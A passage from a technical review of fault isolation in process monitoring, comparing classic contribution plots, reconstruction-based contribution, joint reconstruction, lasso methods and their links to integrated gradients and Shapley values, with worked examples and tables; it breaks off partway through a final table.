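Geometrically, the model is then a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the SPE is the squared distance from it. Moving along any axis that isn't parallel to the plane can reach it from any point. Changing any one reading by the right amount therefore removes the entire SPE, and there is no basis in the calculation for preferring one reading over another.

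Alcala and Qin's three-variable example, in which the classic plot always ranks the same variable first, is a case of this kind. RBC satisfies the theorem there by giving all three variables equal bars, so it does not locate the fault either. In the two-sensor example from the beginning, the measurement (1.5, −1.5) likewise gives both sensors an RBC of 4.5. This tie is correct because an error in either sensor would explain the alarm.

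*On the use of reconstruction-based contribution for fault diagnosis* (Ji, He and Zhou, 2016) calls RBC invalid when the residual space or the space of retained components has only one dimension. With one retained component, every variable with a non-zero loading has an RBC for T² equal to the whole T². Some variables can also tie in larger models. In the four-sensor example with two components kept and two discarded, a fault of size f in sensor 3 gives sensors 3 and 4 the same RBC, f²/2, while sensors 1 and 2 get zero. Variables i and j tie in this way whenever mᵢⱼ² = mᵢᵢmⱼⱼ.

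Ji and colleagues consider three remedies, one of which is to compute RBCs from the combined index. Its matrix is positive definite, meaning that v'Mv is zero only when v is zero, and Alcala and Qin show that the inequality in the theorem is then strict. If the first of the two sensors reads 3 and the second is at its average, the RBCs for the SPE are both 4.5, but those for the combined index are 3.77 and 2.41. The combined index breaks the tie because T² is lower for the explanation that puts the process closer to its average. Preferring that explanation is reasonable when the process usually stays near its average, but T² adds no evidence about the sensors. When the readings are 1.5 and −1.5, both explanations put the process equally far from its average, so the RBCs for the combined index are tied too.

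One of the other two remedies is an RBC based on the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the full covariance matrix to measure how far a measurement lies from the average. The other is a new "chi-square contribution" computed over a moving window of recent measurements. Ji and colleagues compared all three remedies on two numerical examples and a simulated three-tank system.

### Faults of ordinary size

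In a running plant, the other readings are never exactly at their averages, so the theorem holds only approximately, and best for large faults. The proof also bounds the error. Let q₀ be the value the index would have had without the fault. Restoring the faulty reading to its fault-free value lowers the index to q₀, so that variable's RBC is at least the index minus q₀. No other RBC can exceed the index, so a non-faulty variable's RBC can exceed the faulty variable's by at most q₀, which is usually below the alarm limit.

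Suppose sensor 1 in the three-sensor example reads only 1.5 units too high while sensor 2 happens to read −1. The RBCs are then 2.21 for sensor 1 and 2.29 for sensor 2. Although the difference is small, a technician who checks the sensor with the largest RBC would go to the wrong one.

Alcala and Qin tested how often such errors occur with a simulation of six variables driven by three hidden sources plus noise. They built a PCA model from 1,000 normal samples and then generated 2,000 faults, each in one randomly chosen sensor and with a size drawn evenly between 0 and 5. The SPE detected 78.4% of the faults, T² 25.7% and the combined index 76.5%. The next table gives the percentage of detected faults for which the faulty sensor had the largest contribution, with the classic figure first and the RBC figure second:

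| Contributions computed from | Faults detected by SPE | Faults detected by T² | Faults detected by the combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPE | 78.3 / 90.9 | 60.7 / 91.1 | 78.0 / 91.2 |
| T² | 46.8 / 57.6 | 93.8 / 95.8 | 48.0 / 58.3 |
| Combined index | 95.3 / 97.9 | 100 / 100 | 97.0 / 99.0 |

RBC did better in every comparison except one, in which both methods were always right. The T² contributions were much less accurate for faults that the SPE had detected, and RBC was right only 57.6% of the time. Most of those faults were too small to raise a T² alarm, so normal variation probably accounted for much of the T² value. For the faults that T² detected, its contributions were right more than 90% of the time with either method.

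The choice of index mattered at least as much as the correction. For faults detected by the SPE, classic contributions had a success rate of 78.3%. Switching to RBC raised it to 90.9%, while applying the classic formula to the combined index raised it to 95.3%.

Pan and colleagues found a less consistent advantage in a simulation with five process variables and two quality measurements. They added faults of several sizes to the second process variable. These are the percentages of correct results for contributions to their residual index, which has the same form as the SPE:

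| Fault size | Classic | RBC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.8 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |

The classic contributions were slightly better than RBC for faults of size 2 and clearly better for size 3. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to say which method is better for modest faults. With a T²-type index, however, the classic contributions did not identify the faulty variable at any fault size, while RBC was right in 22% of detected cases for the smallest fault and 66% for the largest. The largest fault was at least ten times the variable's normal standard deviation, so a fault may have to be very large before the guarantee applies.

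Engineers can also wait for more measurements before naming a sensor. Cartocci, Costante and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on 18 sensors on a light aircraft in *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis*. They built their models from five flights and tested them on four others, adding artificial errors of up to 3 metres per second to the airspeed readings. Every tenth of a second, their software adds 0.01 to the tally of the sensor with the largest contribution and subtracts 0.005 from the others. It declares a fault when a tally reaches 0.2, which takes at least two seconds. They report that this filter was very effective, particularly in reducing false alarms. They also estimate the sensor's error with the best correction, (Mx)ᵢ / mᵢᵢ. Classic contributions do not provide this estimate.

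### Known fault directions

Many process faults change several variables at once in a fairly fixed pattern. Fouling, for instance, might raise one temperature and lower another by half as much. If engineers know this pattern from earlier incidents, they can write it as a vector d and slide the measurement along d instead of along one sensor's axis. The same derivation gives

RBC along d = (d'Mx)² / (d'Md).

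*Dynamic fault detection and diagnosis for alkaline water electrolyzer* (2024) uses this form of reconstruction for equipment that produces hydrogen from water. When each direction corresponds to a known cause, the method diagnoses the fault as well as isolating it. For example, the largest RBC might indicate fouling, not just the two temperatures involved.

The guarantee also holds for fault directions, by the same short proof. If the measurement consists only of a fault along d, reconstruction along d removes the entire index, and no other direction can remove more. But the correct direction has to be in the engineers' collection. A new type of fault has no entry there, so some other direction will have the largest RBC. Two faults whose directions are indistinguishable under the index will also tie, just as two sensors can.

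In other faults, the affected variables change in varying proportions, so no single direction describes the fault. Dunia and Qin (1998), in *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction*, represent such a fault by a subspace and move the measurement within it to get as close as possible to the model. They also give conditions under which such faults can be detected, reconstructed and distinguished from one another. Comparing subspaces of different sizes only by the fall in the index favors larger ones, because adding a variable to a suspected set can never make the fall smaller. This matters when engineers do not know how many sensors have failed, and reconstructing single variables can then lead them to the wrong one.

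### Kernel models

Linear PCA describes curved relations between variables poorly. Kernel PCA maps each measurement nonlinearly into a space with many more dimensions and performs PCA there. This requires only the inner products between mapped measurements, which a formula called a kernel gives without computing the map itself. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which is 1 when measurements x and y are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows.

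*Online Contribution Rate Based Fault Diagnosis for Nonlinear Industrial Processes* (Peng, Zhang and Li, 2014) explains why ordinary contribution plots do not work for kernel PCA. T² and the SPE can be calculated from kernel values, but the residual lies in the mapped space, where it has no separate entry for each sensor. RBC avoids this problem because it needs only the value of the index before and after a change in one reading. *Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Process Monitoring with Kernel Principal Component Analysis* (Alcala and Qin, 2010) extended RBC to kernel PCA and reported that it worked for simple and complex faults in a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

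The extension has no exact formula for the best correction, because with a Gaussian kernel the index is no longer a parabola in each reading. The software has to search for the lowest point step by step. *Fault detection and estimation using kernel principal component analysis* derives an iterative method for translating the corrected point back into sensor readings and examines different starting points. The starting point can matter because the Gaussian kernel is almost flat far from the normal data. After a large fault, a small change in any reading barely alters the SPE, so a search that begins at the faulty measurement has little to guide it.

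The guarantee is weaker in practice because it depends on the software finding the true minimum for the faulty variable. If it does, the limit on an innocent variable's lead still applies, since the short proof needs only an index that is never negative. A search that stops too early can miss this minimum, and the risk is greatest for large faults, where linear RBC is most reliable. Peng and colleagues also criticise Alcala and Qin's kernel version for giving a biased estimate of the fault.

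Peng and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no reconstruction. It multiplies each reading by a factor, measures how quickly the index changes as that factor moves away from 1, and divides the result by its average in normal operation. For a linear index x'Mx, the result before this division is twice the absolute value of the partial-decomposition contribution. The method avoids the search, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on a linear approximation around the faulty measurement.

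*ABIGX* objects more broadly that most nonlinear versions of RBC still consider each variable independently and neglect the connections between variables. In a linear model, the matrix M describes those connections completely and is the same for every measurement, so engineers can predict which sensors will smear into which. In a kernel model, the connections change with the operating point, so predictions calculated at one point may be wrong at another.

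## Several faults at once, and the case for looking at each variable alone

The guarantee for RBC covers only a fault in one variable, but sensors that share a power supply or a calibration can fail together, and a process fault often changes several readings. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues extended the analysis to two sensors with errors of the same size and concluded that neither RBC nor partial decomposition is certain to identify them. They omitted the proof to save space, but one counterexample is enough to prove this, and the three-sensor model provides one.

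Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both read 7 units too high and sensor 3 is at its average, so x = (7, 7, 0). The SPE is 17.

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (faulty) | Sensor 3 (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Residual | −0.71 | 3.14 | −2.57 |
| Complete-decomposition contribution | 0.5 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Partial-decomposition contribution | −5 | 22 | 0 |
| RBC | 1.9 | 12.1 | 7.2 |

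Sensor 3 is healthy, yet both the classic contribution and the RBC rank it above sensor 1. A technician who tested the two highest-ranked sensors would find one fault and miss the other. Increasing both faults by the same factor would not change the order.

The partial-decomposition contribution of sensor 1 is −5. Ranking the contributions by absolute size would identify the two faulty sensors here. But if a negative contribution needs no separate explanation, as Westerhuis and colleagues argue, sensor 1 appears fault-free.

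### How two faults hide each other

Sensor 1's own fault adds 1.86 to its residual and the fault in sensor 2 subtracts 2.57, which leaves −0.71. If sensor 2 read 5.06 units too high instead of 7, the two effects would cancel, and sensor 1 would have an RBC of zero despite its error of 7 units. In the residual of sensor 3, the effects of the two faults reinforce each other.

The proof for a single fault relied on the whole measurement returning to the average when the faulty reading is corrected. With two faults, correcting one leaves the other in place and can even raise the SPE. Repairing sensor 1, for example, would change the measurement to (0, 7, 0) and raise the SPE from 17 to 40. The change to sensor 1's reading that lowers the SPE most is an increase from 7 to 9.7, further from the correct value of 0, because a higher reading agrees better with the false reading of sensor 2.

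A second fault can also switch off the alarm. In the four-sensor example with two retained components, sensors 3 and 4 normally rise and fall together. If sensor 3 alone reads 2.5 standard deviations too high, the SPE is 3.1, above its 99% limit of about 2.1. If sensor 4 then develops the same error, the SPE drops to zero because the two readings agree again. T² is 7.4, still below its limit of 9.2, so neither index raises an alarm.

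### Reconstructing a set of variables

An obvious response is to correct several readings together. For a suspected set S, the software adjusts every reading in S and leaves the others alone. Let (Mx)ₛ be the entries of Mx that belong to S, and let Mₛₛ be the block of M with the rows and columns of S. If this block has an inverse, the best corrections are Mₛₛ⁻¹(Mx)ₛ, and the index falls by

joint RBC of S = (Mx)ₛ' Mₛₛ⁻¹ (Mx)ₛ.

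For a set of one variable, this is the ordinary RBC. The short proof carries over too. If S contains all the faulty variables and the rest are at their averages, correcting S removes the whole index, and no other set can do better. Other sets can do equally well, though, and in the three-sensor example every pair does:

| Pair corrected | Reconstructed state of the process | Errors attributed to the pair | SPE afterwards |
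|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors 1 and 2 (the faulty pair) | (0, 0, 0) | +7 and +7 | 0 |
| Sensors 1 and 3 | (14, 7, 4.67) | −7 and −4.67 | 0 |
| Sensors 2 and 3 | (7, 3.5, 2.33) | +3.5 and −2.33 | 0 |

With one retained component, the states that the model reproduces perfectly form a line. Any single reading fixes one point on this line, and the software can reach that point by changing the other two. All three explanations in the table produce the same measurement, so the SPE cannot distinguish between them.

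A further assumption can break the tie, but it may be wrong. Choosing the smallest errors would identify sensors 2 and 3 as faulty. Choosing the state closest to the average, as the combined index does, gives the right pair here, but only because the process was at its average. If the process had been at (7, 3.5, 2.33) with faults in sensors 2 and 3, the same rule would have picked sensors 1 and 2.

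Whether the SPE can identify a faulty set depends on the number of faulty sensors, k, and the dimension of the residual space, r, which is the number of variables minus the number of retained components. Each column of M is the pattern of residuals that a unit fault in one sensor produces. Correcting a set removes the whole SPE when the observed residual is a weighted sum of that set's columns. This leads to the following conditions, which assume that readings have no noise:

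- If k is at least r, and any r columns are linearly independent, every set of k sensors removes the whole SPE. Isolation is then impossible.
- If k is less than r, and any k + 1 columns are linearly independent, another set of k sensors can match the faulty one only for special combinations of fault sizes.
- If 2k is at most r, and any 2k columns are linearly independent, no other set of k or fewer sensors can match it, whatever the fault sizes.

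The three-sensor model has r = 2, which is enough to isolate one fault but not two. A plant with 50 sensors and ten components has r = 40, so the dimensions alone allow for 20 simultaneous faults of any size. Noise and nearly parallel columns reduce this number in practice.

### Branch and bound

When the number of faulty variables is unknown, the software cannot just choose the set with the largest joint RBC. He and colleagues point out that correcting every variable would trivially clear any alarm. They therefore accept a set only if correcting it brings the index within its limit and leaving out any one variable would put the index back over the limit.

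The number of sets to check grows very quickly. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five variables from 50. Researchers who remove groups of components from a neural network face the same growth. *A Branch and Bound Method for Isolation of Faulty Variables* (Kariwala, Odiowei and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to find the best set of each size without trying every set.

The method takes one abnormal measurement and a probabilistic PCA model of normal operation, which describes the readings as a few hidden sources plus independent noise of equal variance. The index is the measurement's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average. The method treats a suspected set of variables as missing and computes the expected index given the remaining readings. This expected value is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the remaining variables from their own average, plus one for each missing variable.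 The distance term equals the value that joint reconstruction reaches when M is the inverse covariance matrix, so the two methods differ only in the added count.

The search starts with sets of one variable and moves to larger sets until the best one brings the index below its limit. For each size, the software builds up the group of variables to keep, one variable at a time. Adding a variable never reduces the group's distance from its average, so once a partial group is further from its average than the best complete group found so far, the software can skip every group that contains it. This shortcut, called branch and bound, gives the same answer as an exhaustive search.

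Kariwala and colleagues tested the method on five simulated sensors driven by two hidden sources, with errors in sensors 3 and 4. The alarm limit was 11.07. These are the index values after removing the three best pairs:

| Sensors removed | Errors of 1.5 | Errors of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 (the faulty pair) | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.35 | 6.23 |
| 3 and 5 | 22.51 | 8.68 |

The ordinary contribution plot wrongly included sensor 2 in both cases. Only the faulty pair brings the index below the limit when the errors are larger, but three pairs do when they are smaller, so any of the three is an acceptable explanation of the alarm. The faulty pair still has the lowest value, but its lead is 2.56, which is much weaker evidence than the lead of almost 19 with the larger errors. The residual space here has three dimensions, which would be enough for two faults without noise, so the ambiguity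 comes from the noise.

On the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 52 variables, the method returned one to seven variables for each of 11 faults. The largest set was for a pressure loss in a reactant supply. Finding that set took 3.37 seconds on a laptop, whereas checking all 133,784,560 sets of seven at a millisecond each would have taken more than a day. Kariwala and colleagues explained all seven variables by tracing the drop in feed through the plant. This supports the result, although explaining the variables afterwards is a weaker test than using a fault whose affected variables are known in advance.

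Other results were less specific. For a slow drift in the reaction kinetics, any one of eight variables was enough to bring the index below its limit. For the change in the ratio of two reactants, the method identified only the stripper pressure. Luna Villagómez and Mahalec found that this variable deviates first, but the fault later spreads to many others. A smallest sufficient set explains the alarm but may not include every variable the fault has changed.

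The method is also limited to about 50 variables, according to Kariwala and colleagues. In *Multidimensional Reconstruction-Based Contribution for Multiple Faults Isolation with k-Nearest Neighbor Strategy*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021) also find that the number of combinations slows joint reconstruction, and they use nearby normal measurements to select candidates.

### Contributions without smearing

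*Fault diagnosis using contribution plots without smearing effect on non-faulty variables* (Liu, 2012) also starts from missing data analysis but produces a contribution plot instead of only a list. The method needs the abnormal measurement and a model of normal operation, but no records of earlier faults. It treats candidate variables as missing and calculates contributions only for them. Variables outside the candidate set have no bar in the plot, so the fault cannot smear onto them.

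This depends on choosing the right candidates. If the candidates in the three-sensor example were sensors 2 and 3, the plot would have a bar for the healthy sensor 3 and none for the faulty sensor 1. Liu compared the method with other missing-data approaches on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and the Tennessee Eastman process.

### Selection with the lasso

Other methods replace the search over sets of variables with a single optimisation. The lasso is a regression technique that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which makes many coefficients exactly zero. In fault isolation, the coefficients are the estimated errors of the variables, and variables with non-zero estimates are suspected of being faulty.

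He and colleagues use such a penalty to shorten the list of candidate variables before a branch and bound search. They had found that the search alone could select many variables when a fault was small or moderate. The penalised version limits the sum of the absolute corrections and looks for the smallest limit that brings the index back to normal. The variables it corrects become the candidates for branch and bound. He and colleagues report that this made isolation faster and more accurate. The method works with any monitoring model that allows reconstruction.

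Ebrahimi, Ranjan and Paynabar (2018), in *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems*, use the lasso for the whole isolation step. Their input is the scores on all the principal components, each divided by its standard deviation. They estimate the shift in the variables' averages that best explains these scores, penalising a variable's shift less heavily if its initial unpenalised estimate was large. They set the overall strength of the penalty using a criterion that balances fit against the number of variables. The method assumes that the fault changes only the averages, and only for a few variables.

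Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with an earlier lasso method in simulations with 100 variables. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 when the method names all the faulty variables and no others. These results are for variables correlated only within separate blocks, with 10% of the variables shifted:

| Shift in standard deviations | New method | Earlier lasso method |
|---|---|---|
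| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both methods failed for very small shifts, and the new one was much better for moderate ones. When all the variables were correlated with each other, the difference was smaller, and the earlier method was slightly better in some cases.

The lasso is quick to compute, but it cannot recover information missing from the measurement. Its penalty favours explanations with small total error, and the true explanation may not be one of these. When the lasso is applied to the SPE in the three-sensor example with equal penalties, it never selects sensor 1, whatever the penalty strength. As the penalty decreases, it selects sensor 2 first and then adds sensor 3. The estimated errors approach +3.5 and −2.33 as the penalty approaches zero, which is the explanation with the smallest total error of the three in the earlier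 table.

*Sparse reconstruction-based contribution for multiple fault* applies a similar idea to kernel PCA. The paper requires the estimated fault magnitudes to be non-negative and add up to one, and demonstrates the method on a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

### Recent work

*Sparse Fault Detection in Linear Systems* (Anguluri, 2026) proves an exact link between the lasso and single-fault scores. The setting is a machine that receives one brief disturbance at an unknown time through an unknown input. The machine's starting state is also unknown, so the calculation first removes any part of the measurements that a starting state could have produced. The score for each combination of time and input then has the same formula as RBC along a known fault direction, divided by the noise variance.

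Anguluri shows that a suitably weighted lasso gives a non-zero estimate exactly when the largest single-fault score exceeds the alarm threshold. The lasso therefore raises the same alarms as the single-fault scores, but it also estimates the faults.

In a simulation of two connected masses, the test detected a disturbance in 95% of trials. It estimated its timing to within one step in 85% but identified the correct input in only 72%. Anguluri suggests that identification was less accurate because the two inputs' patterns are similar, with a correlation of 0.95. By the earlier formula for smearing between two variables, the wrong input then receives about 90% of the right one's score (0.95²) even without noise. Anguluri leaves disturbances in several inputs to future work.

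*Multivariable Geometric Laplace Transform and Fault Detection in Distributed-Converter Lines* (2026) considers several simultaneous faults at unknown positions along an electrical line. Because the faults' effects add up, the problem is to find a few positions whose combined patterns match the residual. One of the paper's two procedures refines the positions by least squares and is accurate when the faults are well separated. The other uses a group lasso, which keeps or drops all four components of the fault at each position together.

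Other new methods still score variables one at a time. In *Fault Detection and Diagnosis using Reconstruction-based DiGLPP* (2025), Ali and Gao combine ordinary RBC with a model that also includes earlier measurements. They test it on a simulated column that separates ethanol from water. When the condenser outlet temperature drifted, RBC with a PCA-based model highlighted four of the ten variables, while their method highlighted two, the feed composition and the reflux ratio. Ali and Gao present this as a more reliable diagnosis, but neither method highlighted the condenser outlet temperature, which was one of the ten variables, so the shorter list is not clearly more accurate.

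### Isolating one variable at a time

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues repeated their six-variable simulation with errors of the same size and sign in two randomly chosen sensors. Classic contributions to the SPE correctly isolated at most 7% of these double faults, whatever the fault size, compared with 6.7% for picking two of the six variables at random. They propose the much simpler alternative of looking at each variable alone.

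Partial decomposition did best of the three contribution methods, probably because it multiplies by the reading itself. RBC, the best method for single faults with the SPE, did worse. Ranking the variables by the absolute value of their scaled readings did better overall than any of the three.

Van den Kerkhof and colleagues conclude that engineers should use all the variables together to detect a fault, but isolate it by looking at how far each variable is from its own average. This has the same effect as setting the off-diagonal weights in the contribution formulas to zero. They make an exception for models whose components have a clear physical meaning, which they say is seldom the case. In such a model, an abnormal score can point to the part of the process that has changed, and so identify a group of related variables.

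Their simulation favours this advice in one respect. Its equations give each variable a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the errors ranged from 0.1 to 4, or up to about ten standard deviations. Over most of that range, the error alone exceeds the three standard deviations that an ordinary control chart typically allows.

The main objection is that a fault can break the relation between variables while each one stays within its normal range, as in Kourti and MacGregor's example of the lot that passed both charts. Looking at each variable alone can then point to the wrong sensor. Suppose five thermometers measure the same stream, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, and the model keeps one component. The stream is cooler than usual, so four of them correctly read −1.5. The fifth reads 2 units too high and shows 0.5:

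| | Faulty thermometer | Each healthy thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled reading | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Classic contribution to the SPE | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| RBC | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The SPE is 3.2, well above its 99% limit of 1.33. The faulty thermometer's reading is the closest to its average, so ranking by scaled readings puts it last, while both contribution methods put it clearly first. This is consistent with the simulation by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, where RBC and partial decomposition did better than the scaled readings for small errors in a single sensor, and all three reached 100% as the errors grew.

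Contributions are reliable in the thermometer example because most of the thermometers are healthy. If a shared calibration error made three of the five read 2 units too high, the two healthy ones would have the largest contributions, at 1.44 each, compared with 0.64 for each faulty one. They would also be furthest from their averages, and a search for the smallest sufficient set would return them. An engineer would need outside evidence, such as a separately calibrated thermometer, to find the real fault.

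## Where the two fields use the same formulas

For an index of the form x'Mx, several machine learning attribution methods produce exactly the same contributions that engineers were already plotting. The methods differ mainly in the baseline they compare a measurement with, and this choice largely determines how much they smear.

### Three attribution methods

Let F(x) be the output in question, such as a fault detection index or a classifier's score for one label. The simplest method multiplies each input by the gradient:

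gradient times input = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

For a linear model, the gradient times the input is each input times its weight. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point but shows that it fails when the output levels off. The paper's example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for the rise.

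Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ between b and x.

These scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. Usually, 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to estimate the average.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the players. For a model, the calculation starts with every input at its baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each with the resulting change in the output. An input's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls this version the baseline Shapley value, to distinguish it from versions that use a different treatment for inputs that have not been switched.

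### The link to partial decomposition

Now let F be the index x'Mx and let the baseline be zero, the average of normal operation. The gradient is 2Mx, so

gradient times input = 2xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ.

Between the baseline and x, the gradient grows steadily from zero to 2Mx. Its average is Mx, which gives

IGᵢ = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ.

This is the partial-decomposition contribution. Gradient times input is twice as large because it uses the slope at the end of the line, where the index is steepest, so it ranks the sensors in the same order but adds up to twice the index. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of a network's internal components, can have a similar first-order error.

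The Shapley value leads to the same formula. Switching on sensor i adds mᵢᵢxᵢ² to the index, plus 2mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each sensor j that is already on. Sensor j comes before sensor i in half of all orders, so the average credit is

mᵢᵢxᵢ² + Σⱼ mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵢ(Mx)ᵢ, where j runs over the other sensors.

Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances*, proved this for the squared Mahalanobis distance, where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The argument above requires only that M be symmetric, so it also covers the SPE, T² and the combined index. The formula avoids the sum in the general definition of the Shapley value, which with 50 sensors runs over more than 500 trillion subsets for each sensor. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) extends the decomposition to whole curves, dividing the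 distance among stretches of time as well as variables.

The identity also gives partial decomposition a justification that the algebra alone did not provide. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser point out that, if absent variables take their average values, partial decomposition is the only way of dividing the distance that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the distance, variables with the same effect get the same share, and a variable's share does not fall when its effects grow. These conditions are meant to make the division fair, but they do not ensure that the largest share goes to the faulty sensor.

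Mayrhofer and Filzmoser also compute a score for each pair of variables, 2xⱼxₖmⱼₖ, which is the shared term. For two sensors with correlation 0.8 that read 1.5 and −1.5, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 22.5 and the pair's score is 10. The large pair score indicates that the readings don't follow their usual relation, which neither sensor's own share would show.

Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value give the same attributions for any quadratic function when they use the same baseline, so they always match for a PCA monitor. They can differ for other functions, including neural networks. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the cube of the sum of two inputs, 5 and 1, with a baseline of zero. Of the total of 216, integrated gradients assign 180 to the first input and 36 to the second, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46.

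### How the baseline affects smearing

For a baseline b other than zero, the average gradient is M(x + b), so

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ)(M(x + b))ᵢ.

*ABIGX* proves that the classic SPE contribution and RBC are also integrated gradients. For the classic contribution, the baseline is the nearest point with zero residual, b = PP'x, so x − b is the residual, Mx. Since Mb is zero, the average gradient along the path from b to x is also Mx. Integrated gradients multiplies these two terms for each variable, so the attribution for variable i is its squared residual.

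For RBC, the baseline for each variable is the measurement with only that variable moved to its reconstructed value. Since the measurement differs from this baseline only in that variable, completeness attributes the entire fall in the index to it, and this fall is its RBC.

The first proof relies on a property of the SPE. For T², using the nearest point where the statistic is zero gives (PP'x)ᵢ(Mx)ᵢ, which generally differs from the classic T² contribution when the model keeps several components.

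The three-sensor model shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the plant is running below average, at (−6, −3, −2), a state that the model reproduces perfectly. Sensor 1 then starts to read 7 units too high, so the measurement is (1, −3, −2) and the SPE is 13. Integrated gradients from four baselines give:

| Baseline | Equivalent formula | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (innocent) | Sensor 3 (innocent) |
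|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of normal operation, (0, 0, 0) | Partial decomposition | 1.86 | 7.71 | 3.43 |
| Nearest point with zero residual, (−0.86, −0.43, −0.29) | Classic SPE contribution | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 |
| Each sensor's own reconstructed value (−6, 0.15 and −0.13) | RBC | 13 | 8.1 | 3.2 |
| Fault-free state, (−6, −3, −2) | None | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The first two baselines rank sensor 2 first, although it is healthy. Partial decomposition identified the right sensor in the earlier example because the plant happened to be at its average. Here the fault has moved sensor 1 close to its average, so sensor 1 gets a small score.

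The last row has no smearing. Integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value both give zero to any input that equals its baseline, whatever the function. If the baseline is the fault-free state, only the faulty sensors can have a nonzero score. But an engineer who knew that state would already know which sensors were faulty, so in practice the baseline has to be an estimate, and errors in it cause smearing.

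*ABIGX* obtains its estimate from an adversarial attack, which searches for a small input change that alters a model's output as much as possible. Reconstructing a single variable is the same optimisation problem as an attack limited to changing one input. The paper's method, also called ABIGX, lets all the inputs change within a distance limit and then computes integrated gradients from the result. The method works for neural networks as well as PCA.

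Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about baselines of this kind. An attacker can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that a network's score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture is the baseline for explaining an elephant photograph, the attribution scores can reflect oddities of the altered picture. The researchers prefer a baseline without signal, such as a black image. The second row of the table has a similar problem. The faulty reading has pulled the baseline away from the true state, so the healthy sensors differ from the baseline and get large scores.

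### Estimating absent values from the others

Setting an absent sensor to its average can create a combination of readings that never occurs in the plant. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent inputs: drawing them at random from the data, drawing them conditional on the other inputs, and following the causal structure of the data. The conditional method is closest to fault reconstruction, which also estimates a suspect reading from the other readings.

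The link is exact when the index is the squared Mahalanobis distance and normal data follow a Gaussian distribution. The software replaces one reading with random draws from its distribution given the other readings, and records the average fall in the index. The index is lowest when the reading equals the mean of this distribution, and the spread of the draws around that mean adds 1 to the index on average. The average fall is therefore RBC minus 1, so it ranks the sensors in the same order as RBC. A conditional Shapley value also averages over cases where several variables are absent, so it generally does not equal RBC.

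Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, tested conditional Shapley values on a PCA model of cars. The data described each car by 11 features, such as price, weight and engine size. Takeishi fitted eight components to 300 cars and used another 87 for testing. Each of the 957 trials replaced one feature of one test car with the highest value of that feature in the test set. A second series used the lowest value. These are the percentages of trials in which the altered feature ranked first or in the top three:

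| | Highest value: first | Highest value: top three | Lowest value: first | Lowest value: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residuals | 31.6 | 60.5 | 27.1 | 47.1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 48.4 | 80.1 | 48.4 | 71.0 |

In one trial the altered feature was the car's weight, but engine size had the largest residual. The Shapley values did clearly better overall, although they still ranked the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. Some of those trials were nearly impossible because a car whose value was already close to the highest barely changed. The comparison did not include RBC, so it does not show whether averaging over subsets improves on reconstructing one feature at a time.

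The conditional distribution was available here because Takeishi used a probabilistic form of PCA. For most models the distribution is unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so the software has to approximate it.

Conditional values can also give credit to inputs that the model does not use. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten measurements, and the finished model used only three. The other seven still had non-zero conditional Shapley values, but their baseline Shapley values were all zero. If an "innocent" input is one that the model does not use, only the conditional values smear here. In plant monitoring, an innocent variable is one that the fault did not change, and by that definition Takeishi's results favour the conditional values over the plain residuals.

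### Neural fault detectors

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then approximately reconstructs it, much as PCA does but with nonlinear functions. *ABIGX* used two kinds of measure to test five ways of explaining an autoencoder's SPE on 14 faults of the Tennessee Eastman process.

The correctness score is the chance that a randomly chosen root-cause variable ranks above a randomly chosen other variable, so guessing would score 0.5. The consistency score depends only on the model. The test starts from a normal measurement and switches variables to their faulty values in order of their contributions, largest first. The score is high if the SPE rises quickly.

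| Method | Correctness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Classic contribution | 0.326 | 0.896 |
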